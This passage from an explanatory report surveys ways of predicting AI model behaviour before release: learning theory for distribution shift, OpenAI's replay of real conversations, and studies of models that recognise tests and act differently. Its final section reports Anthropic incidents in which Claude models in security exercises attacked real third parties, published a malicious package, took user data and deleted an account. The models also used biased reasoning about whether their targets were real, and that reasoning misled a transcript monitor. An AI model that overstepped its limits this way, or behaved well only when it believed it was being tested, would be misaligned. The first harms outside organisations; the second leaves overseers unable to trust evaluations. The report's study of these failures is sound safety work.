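| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform bits | Yes | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |

With 100 variables and a 10 percent error target, handling all halfspaces takes about 40,000 steps without noise and $10^{200}$ with noise, ignoring hidden constants and logarithmic factors. For some classes, proving that a rule carries over is much harder than learning it. Klivans and colleagues show that convex regions under Gaussian inputs take about $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps to learn, up to smaller factors in the exponent, but at least $2^{\Omega(d)}$ steps when the two requirements above must be met.

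*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) tests the discrepancy more directly. In one version, the tester rejects the new data if their average squared value along any direction exceeds 2. Otherwise, it checks the discrepancy only for classifiers relevant to the one it has learned.

Stavropoulos tightens the error bound for noisy labels. Under the earlier definition, if the best rule is wrong 5 percent of the time and nothing has changed, the learner may be wrong 15 percent of the time. He requires that, for every rule $g$ in the class, the learner's classifier disagrees with $g$ on new inputs at most as often as $g$ is wrong on old ones, plus $\epsilon$. The learner can check this requirement without new labels, and meeting it limits the new error to $\lambda + \epsilon$, or about 10 percent in this example. Stavropoulos also proves that learning halfspaces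 with Gaussian inputs under this stricter requirement takes at least $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ time for a broad family of algorithms that use only averages of the data.

### Rejecting single inputs, even from an attacker

Rejecting the whole new dataset is wasteful if most of it is fine. In PQ learning, introduced by Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) in *Beyond Perturbations*, the learner outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. With $P$ as the old distribution, $Q$ as the new one and $f$ as the correct rule, it must satisfy

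$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x \notin S] + \Pr_{x\sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)] \le \epsilon$$

The first term limits rejections of old inputs, because no learner can guarantee that it will accept new inputs that might be completely unfamiliar. The second term measures errors as a share of all new inputs, including the rejected ones. If the learner rejects 90 percent of new inputs, an overall error rate of 1 percent means that it gets 10 percent of the accepted inputs wrong.

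The researchers' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains $h$ on the old data. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every old example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the new ones. If it finds one, it rejects every input where the two disagree, then searches again among the remaining inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the new examples, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

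When the search ends, $h$ must make few errors on the accepted new examples. The correct rule $f$ belongs to the class and agrees with $h$ on all the old data, so if $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the accepted new examples, $f$ would be a rival and the search would continue. Rejectron also never rejects an old example, so it will rarely reject further inputs from the same source.

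The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the old data, the correct rule, the trained classifier and the learner's code, and then chooses the whole batch of new inputs. Unlike certified robustness, PQ learning sets no limit on how much the attacker may alter a picture. The learner has the advantage of choosing $S$ after seeing the batch.

This matters if an attacker finds one ordinary-looking input that gets a wrong answer and submits it thousands of times. A filter fixed in advance that accepts the input once will accept every copy, but Rejectron can detect that a rival classifier would answer a large part of the batch differently. Goldwasser and colleagues used handwritten letters to simulate both this attack and a natural shift from lower-case letters to a mix of lower-case and capitals. The simplest version of a Rejectron variant that needs no labels achieved high accuracy,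 and most of the letters it rejected were adversarial or capitals.

An attacker who needs only one success can still get through. With an error limit of 1 percent, a batch of 10,000 inputs may contain 100 successful attacks. The learner also has to wait for the batch, so it cannot stop a harmful input that requires an immediate answer. The theorem limits how many unaltered inputs the learner rejects, so an attacker cannot use the filter to block large numbers of ordinary users.

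The amount of data required depends on the VC dimension, which is 2 for intervals on a line. In that case, with 10,000 old and 10,000 new examples, the theorem for attacker-chosen batches limits both errors and false rejections to about 7.6 percent, at 99 percent confidence. With a million of each, the limit is about 0.9 percent. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning where rejections could fall mainly on one group, such as dark-skinned people when a face classifier was trained mostly on light-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more varied data instead.

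Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient method for rejecting whole datasets can be turned into one for rejecting single inputs, provided the original method works for every distribution of old data. They start with a batch of $m$ old inputs that the method accepts and replace them one at a time with new inputs until the method rejects the batch. At least one replacement must raise the chance of rejection by roughly $1/m$ or more. That replacement gives a weak test for telling a new input from an old one. The researchers combine many such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and reject the regions that contain almost only new inputs.

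The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the old inputs, both tasks are computationally hard even for halfspaces, under standard beliefs about which problems are hard. The researchers avoid this hardness by letting the learner query the correct labels of inputs it chooses before seeing the new data.

Progress has been faster when researchers make assumptions about the old inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient PQ algorithm for rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces, when the old inputs follow a log-concave distribution. The algorithm repeatedly uses the learned classifier's answers to find a region that contains far more new inputs than old ones, then rejects that region.

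### When OOD detection can be learned

Many OOD detectors have to be built before any new inputs arrive. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call the task learnable if there is an algorithm whose expected error approaches the best achievable as the old sample grows, for every pair of old and OOD distributions under consideration.

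When the two distributions overlap, error-free detection is impossible, and the task is generally unlearnable even by this weaker standard. Suppose old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. The best detector accepts everything between 0.5 and 1 if 1 percent of inputs in use are OOD, but rejects everything there if 99 percent are. The old data are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which detector the algorithm should choose.

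Fang and colleagues prove that, even when overlap is ruled out, the task is learnable for ordinary fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has $256^{3072}$ possible versions, so the theorem offers little practical help.

The assumption that restores learnability is called compatibility. It requires that, for each old distribution, a single detector be nearly as good as possible on the old inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. If the inputs are bounded and only finitely many old distributions are possible, compatibility is necessary and sufficient for learnability. Compatibility fails in the overlap example because accepting the shared region is best for old inputs, while rejecting it is best for OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single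 OOD detector will work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* gives a more concrete condition, a minimum distance $\tau$ between old and OOD inputs. Under this condition, a detector that accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of an old example never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer in-range inputs as the old sample grows. The number of examples needed can grow quickly with the dimension. One example in each of 200 small cells is enough to guarantee that every point of a unit square is within 0.1 of an example. For a ten-dimensional cube, the same construction needs $10^{15}$ cells.

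Seeing the new inputs doesn't fully solve the problem if they arrive as an unlabelled mixture. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a two-worlds argument to limit detectors that adapt to such a stream. If a share $\pi$ of the stream is OOD and the detector guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, then in the worst case it can retain at most this share of its detection power:

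$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\pi = 0.1$, this is about 34 percent. To do better, the detector needs labels or an assumption that distinguishes the two cases.

A check that reduces each input to one score can also miss changes in the inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, under mild conditions, some changes leave the distribution of the score exactly the same. For instance, if the score is an image's average brightness, the check would miss a rearrangement of the pixels in every image.

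### The distance to large neural networks

The theorems do cover some neural networks. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, give a learner that accepts or rejects whole datasets for networks that predict a number. For one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units, it runs in polynomial time if the old inputs are bounded and meet a technical condition on how heavy their tails are. For deeper networks of a more general type, the running time contains the factor

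$$2^{\tilde O(k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon)}$$

where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer and $t$ is the depth. With $k = 100$, $t = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is $2^{40{,}000}$. This is only an upper limit for one algorithm, and a faster one may exist. But these methods also train their own model by fitting polynomials or similar functions, so they do not certify a large network that someone has already trained in the usual way.

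PQ learning places fewer restrictions on the inputs, but it needs an impractical amount of data. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the theorem for attacker-chosen batches needs about 800 billion labelled old examples, and as many new ones, to guarantee limits of 1 percent. Networks with billions of weights have far higher VC dimensions. Real networks often do much better than these worst-case formulas predict, but results on past data don't prove anything about a new distribution.

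The theorems might be more useful for a small part of a large model. Many classifiers end with a linear layer, which applies halfspaces to the network's internal features. An operator could test whether new features fall near the halfspaces' boundaries or have unusual moments. The proof would still require that some simple rule on these features gives the right answer for both old and new inputs. If the network maps a safe input and an unsafe one to the same features, as in counterexamples like Zhao and colleagues', this requirement isn't met, and no test of the features can detect the problem.

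For a fixed model, labeling a modest number of new cases can replace all of these methods. If an operator labels 600 cases chosen at random from the new distribution, then with 95 percent confidence the model's true error rate on that distribution is at most 5 percentage points above the measured rate, regardless of the network's size.

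## Predicting a chatbot's behaviour by replaying real conversations

Before a company releases a chatbot, it has no cases from the new distribution to randomly sample and label, but it does have people's conversations with the previous model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents Deployment Simulation, a method that gives those conversations to the new model and counts how often it misbehaves.

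Developers usually test chatbots on prompts written for the test or chosen for their difficulty, so they have to ask whether the results carry over to ordinary use. Deployment Simulation draws its tests from ordinary use instead.

### Five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the procedure for a candidate model $X$ that will replace a model $Y$:

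1. Sample user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with $Y$. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the rest.
2. Have $X$ write the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any finds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
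5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with $X$ and compare.

The method depends on uniform sampling. If 1 percent of messages ask for medical advice, about 1 percent of the replayed ones will too, even if nobody thought to include medical advice. The share of bad replies in the sample therefore estimates their share in real use. A collection of hard prompts can't provide this estimate, because nobody knows how often such hard prompts occur in real use.

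The replay is an approximation because the earlier replies in each conversation come from $Y$, while in real use $X$ would be continuing from its own. It also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to $X$. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Step 5 tests the sampling and the set-up but not the grading, because GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed and the real replies. If it missed half of the lies in each set, the forecast would still match the measured rate, but both would be half the true rate.

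### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about what a tool returned. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the set-up and registered new ones on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the baseline figures, both of which had made their method look better.

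The typical forecast was close. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7.

The researchers compared simulation with an existing method, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose rate in use changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where the Challenging Prompts produced no failures in any of the models and so could not indicate a direction. Without the extremism cases, simulation's lead shrinks to 9 against 7 out of 10.

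A cruder method, which is to assume that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model, did better. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast off by | "No change" off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
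| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The researchers had chosen a scoring rule in advance. If $p$ is the forecast and $\hat\theta$ the observed rate, the loss is

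$$-\hat\theta\,\log p-(1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)$$

and a lower loss is better. Simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, and the test of whether it was better overall gave p = 0.66. Common behaviours dominate this average. Simulation predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half when they in fact rose by a fifth, and this one miss cost more than the excellent forecast for lying about tools had gained.

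Simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on rates that changed, and nobody can identify those categories before the release. Still, developers most need to know about large changes. On this evidence, a forecast of a big rise is a good reason to investigate, but a forecast of a low rate offers little reassurance.

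### Two sources of error

The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

To find out why, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed its own conversations to it. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when $X$ answers conversations taken from $Y$, and $r(X)$ for the rate in real use. The error then splits into two factors:

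$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}$$

The first factor compares old and new conversations in the same replay set-up, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares replay with real use for the same model and the same kind of conversation, so it measures how poorly the set-up imitates the product.

The first factor was never larger than about 2.5 in either direction. The set-up must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error, and it was also the main source of the other large errors. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live product's and has since been replaced. Tools whose results depend on the outside world, such as web search, are a more lasting problem.

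A check on the inputs would have missed this problem, because the assumption that failed was about the machinery around the model.

The conversations also change over time. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January, and the GPT-5.4 outcomes from two weeks in March. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. Some of this variation comes from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent weeks.

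### Conversations outside the sample

The main study has an unusually clear range, because the researchers list what they left out. They used only ChatGPT conversations with "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build products on the model
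- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- employees' conversations and Temporary Chats
- any conversation with a file attached

Most of these conditions are easy to check. A law firm that sends contracts to GPT-5.4 through the API is outside the range on two counts, so it can learn little from the forecasts about its own error rates. The effect of privacy settings is harder to check, because people who opt out of sharing or open a Temporary Chat may well ask about more sensitive things, and the included conversations can't show whether they do.

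The sample size also limits how rare a failure the method can measure. According to OpenAI, the limit is about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day.

Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed must be more common than listed ones to be detected. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds. The researchers calculate that this rules out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, and only if the audit never misses a kind that occurs ten or more times. The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive is that, when run retrospectively on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which was new with that model and fairly common.

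Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, much as weighted conformal prediction corrects for a different mix of patients. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is of a risky type and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those, so that these failures occur in one in 10 million conversations overall. Replaying 100,000 risky conversations would produce about ten failures, while replaying 100,000 random ones would almost certainly produce none. But the developer would have to search 100 million conversations to find that many risky ones, and would learn nothing about rare failures in conversations that look harmless.

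Old conversations are also a poor guide to how a model with new abilities will behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for very long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company noticed the failures during limited internal use and paused access. Replaying conversations with shorter-running models would probably not have helped, because few of those conversations would have been long enough for the new model to fail in the same way. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to such a jump in abilities.

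### Agents with simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files and servers it used will have changed by the time anyone replays the task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They let it consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only connections to network services.

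They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, using only tasks for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of work that GPT-5.4 had done. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, was then given the real and simulated endings and had to identify the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

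That is a large improvement, but the tool simulator was also GPT-5.4, and a model may be bad at spotting its own mistakes. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks provides better evidence, because it gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones, which OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". It is unclear how well this holds for a model that works differently from its predecessor. When the new model takes a different path, the original run is less useful to the simulator, and forecasts matter most for those tasks.

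### Replays by outsiders

Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to see how well an outsider could do. WildChat's users had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish what they wrote. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64 percent of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50 percent.

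In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the raw prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. WildChat contains little useful data on these six kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting.

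The same researchers had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. Eleven of those models also appear in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for inventing high-stakes test scenarios, and the two rankings of these models agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). This may be because conduct in everyday chats predicts conduct when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts, in which case neither would be much help in predicting rare, severe failures.

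Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project agreed in November 2026. Staff from Transluce, an outside research organisation, will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

### Models that recognise a test

Every guarantee based on testing depends on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Unlike a landing camera, a language model can often distinguish tests from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it.

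Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of cases when it believes it is in a test and in 5 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises 96 percent of test cases, the measured rate is

$$0.96\times 0.1\% + 0.04\times 5\% \approx 0.3\%$$

In real use, where the chatbot rarely identifies a conversation as a possible test, the rate is about 5 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the test estimate, but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in real use.

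Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model. The scheming tests in the table check for deception and sabotage, the reward-hacking tests check for cheating on a task, and SWE-Bench is a standard set of programming problems.

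| | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The 26.8 percent comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests, which gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the others, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test.

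Simulation and real use match partly because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations. A newer model might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecasts suggest that it didn't notice, or at least didn't say so. GPT-5.4 mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning for 2.7 per 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use.

Awareness of being tested can be far more common in purpose-built tests of newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.2, which come from different tests and measures. It also includes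 cases where the model only suspected a test, and suspicion does not necessarily change a model's behaviour.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards) fell from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

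In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests of agents than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A developer therefore can't simply assume that a model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests and add a margin to allow for it.

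Developers could measure how evaluation awareness affects each model's behaviour, but they don't always publish the results. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or in which direction.

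A model's awareness of being tested may also become harder to detect. OpenAI found that an earlier model, o3, mentioned alignment tests in 2 percent of cases early in one stage of its training and in 20.6 percent later, although that stage contained no alignment tasks. In one test that let the model falsify a log, metagaming then fell from 55 percent to 3 percent by release, and misbehaviour fell from 95 percent to under 1 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its suspicions.

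Replay avoids most of the cues that let a model recognise a test, but it can't find rare failures. The tests that can find them are the ones models recognise most easily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) therefore lists Deployment Simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. A model can also mistake reality for a test. This may have happened in the incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into outside systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

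## Security tests of Claude that reached real computer systems

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it measures how well the model can break into computers. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model attacks a fictional company and must retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from one of the company's machines. The safety argument is that the model can attack anything it reaches because everything it can reach is fictional. This assumes that the test network is not connected to the internet.

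In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which that assumption was false. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them on July 30. In September Anthropic added a fourth, which dated from January. All four happened in exercises that the same outside partner had built. A misconfiguration gave the models access to the live internet, and neither company knew about it.

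### An ordinary exercise on an open network

Much about these runs was the same as in any other exercise of this kind.

| Feature | Ordinary exercise | The four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Capture the flag, fictional scenario | Same |
| Goal | Break in and retrieve the flag | Same |
| Prompt | No internet access | Same |
| Cyber safeguards | Switched off, to measure full ability | Same |
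| Network | Sealed | Open to the internet |
| Systems within reach | Fictional | Fictional ones and real third parties |
| Route to the flag | Available inside the exercise | Lost or not found in three incidents, unclear in the fourth |

The prompt would have been the same whether or not it was true, so nobody could have detected the problem by checking the model's instructions. A test connection from the model's own machine might also have missed it, because in one exercise the route to the internet ran through the machines the model was meant to attack.

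The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. They could therefore be read as allowing any target the model could reach, just as Waymo's approved domain could be read as allowing closed lanes because it didn't mention them.

Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious software package in a public repository. It eventually succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic thinks such a package may have been the intended solution, but only inside the simulation.

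Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target and then came across a real company with almost the same name. In four runs, it attacked that company's systems. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.

An internal research model lost its target when the test software shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model looked for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's systems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, which was the right fallback, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it entered a third party's machine.

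### Two searches through old transcripts

Anthropic began searching its test runs for unauthorised access on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It stopped its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by July 24. The search covered 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before its announcement, and neither had noticed anything.

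That search was incomplete because it covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. It therefore relied on the company's knowledge of its own test set-ups, and that knowledge had just proved unreliable. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, found a further set of runs with internet access, including the Opus 4.6 incident.

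Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that contained traces of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity. This is a much better search, though it would miss a case that left no such trace or that Claude misjudged.

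METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks.

### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents more on the test set-up and how people ran it than on the models' alignment. The models had been told they had no internet access, and their written reasoning often described the real systems as simulated. If that reasoning reflected an honest mistake, the remedy was to fix the network. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack after recognising a real company.

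By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' own conduct. The full assessment in September named two failings, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to continue with a task even if it could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

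Part of the evidence for bias comes from a test in which Anthropic showed the tool results Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified such signs in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. In 72 percent it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question.

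The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies saw the results without the prompt. A model told it is in a simulation has a legitimate reason to doubt signs that its environment is real, but that reason should weaken as the signs accumulate. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven signs would then make the real internet the more likely explanation, and Mythos 5's run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

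As the test went on, however, Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether they might. Shortly after committing to publishing the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88 percent of its answers. This fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

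Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the question described the reply as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Anthropic also examined the model's internal states and found hints of doubt that were missing from its written reasoning, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

### Editing the evidence

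To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic cut the transcripts off at chosen points, edited them and let the model continue. In the longer replays, a second Claude model simulated the tools' responses. The method is similar to OpenAI's replaying of conversations, except that Anthropic changed one thing at a time to see whether it affected behaviour.

The table shows the share of replays in which each model continued. The measures differ, so only rows for the same model can be compared.

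| Model | Edit | Went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner refusing permission | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
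| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Details changed to make the company look fictional | 100% |
| Research model | Reasoning that begins by stating that the setting is real | 0% |

For Mythos 5, these replays start where it was about to commit to publishing the package. With the added signs of reality, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it was no less likely to proceed. Only the unambiguous statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of replays.

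A reminder of the task's limits had a strong effect that faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of replays when Anthropic inserted the reminder immediately before its next action, in 55 percent when one turn of the model's own work came in between, and in 40 percent when three turns did. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent actions give it a kind of momentum, and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

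Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, about whether it had permission to access the system. When asked, it answered 89 percent of the time that the company was real, so further evidence of this made no difference. But it also answered 75 percent of the time that it had permission, and when asked who had granted it, answered every time that nobody had. A check on whether the target was real would have given the right answer without stopping the attack, because the test's safety also depended on whether the target was in scope.

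The research model investigated at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66 percent of its evidence pointed to a real system, while the model itself had judged that 31 percent did. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion three times in four.

The model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, was also partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. But it might never stop if whatever kept it going in one block also kept it going in the next. Anthropic doesn't know which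 is closer to the truth.

Giving the model a better fallback had a larger effect. Anthropic edited the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With this change, the model gave up within four turns in every replay that started from the point where it lost its target.

### A check that depends on the model's own judgement

The intended safeguard was the sealed network. It failed, and nobody was watching the runs live, so the only remaining membership check was the model's own judgement of whether its surroundings were real. This was a poor check because the model could continue its task only if it concluded that its surroundings were simulated, or at least in scope. DLR's drone, by contrast, measured its altitude with instruments unconnected to its task of finding people.

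The same bias can cause a second check to fail if that check relies on the model's explanations. An Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when it could not.

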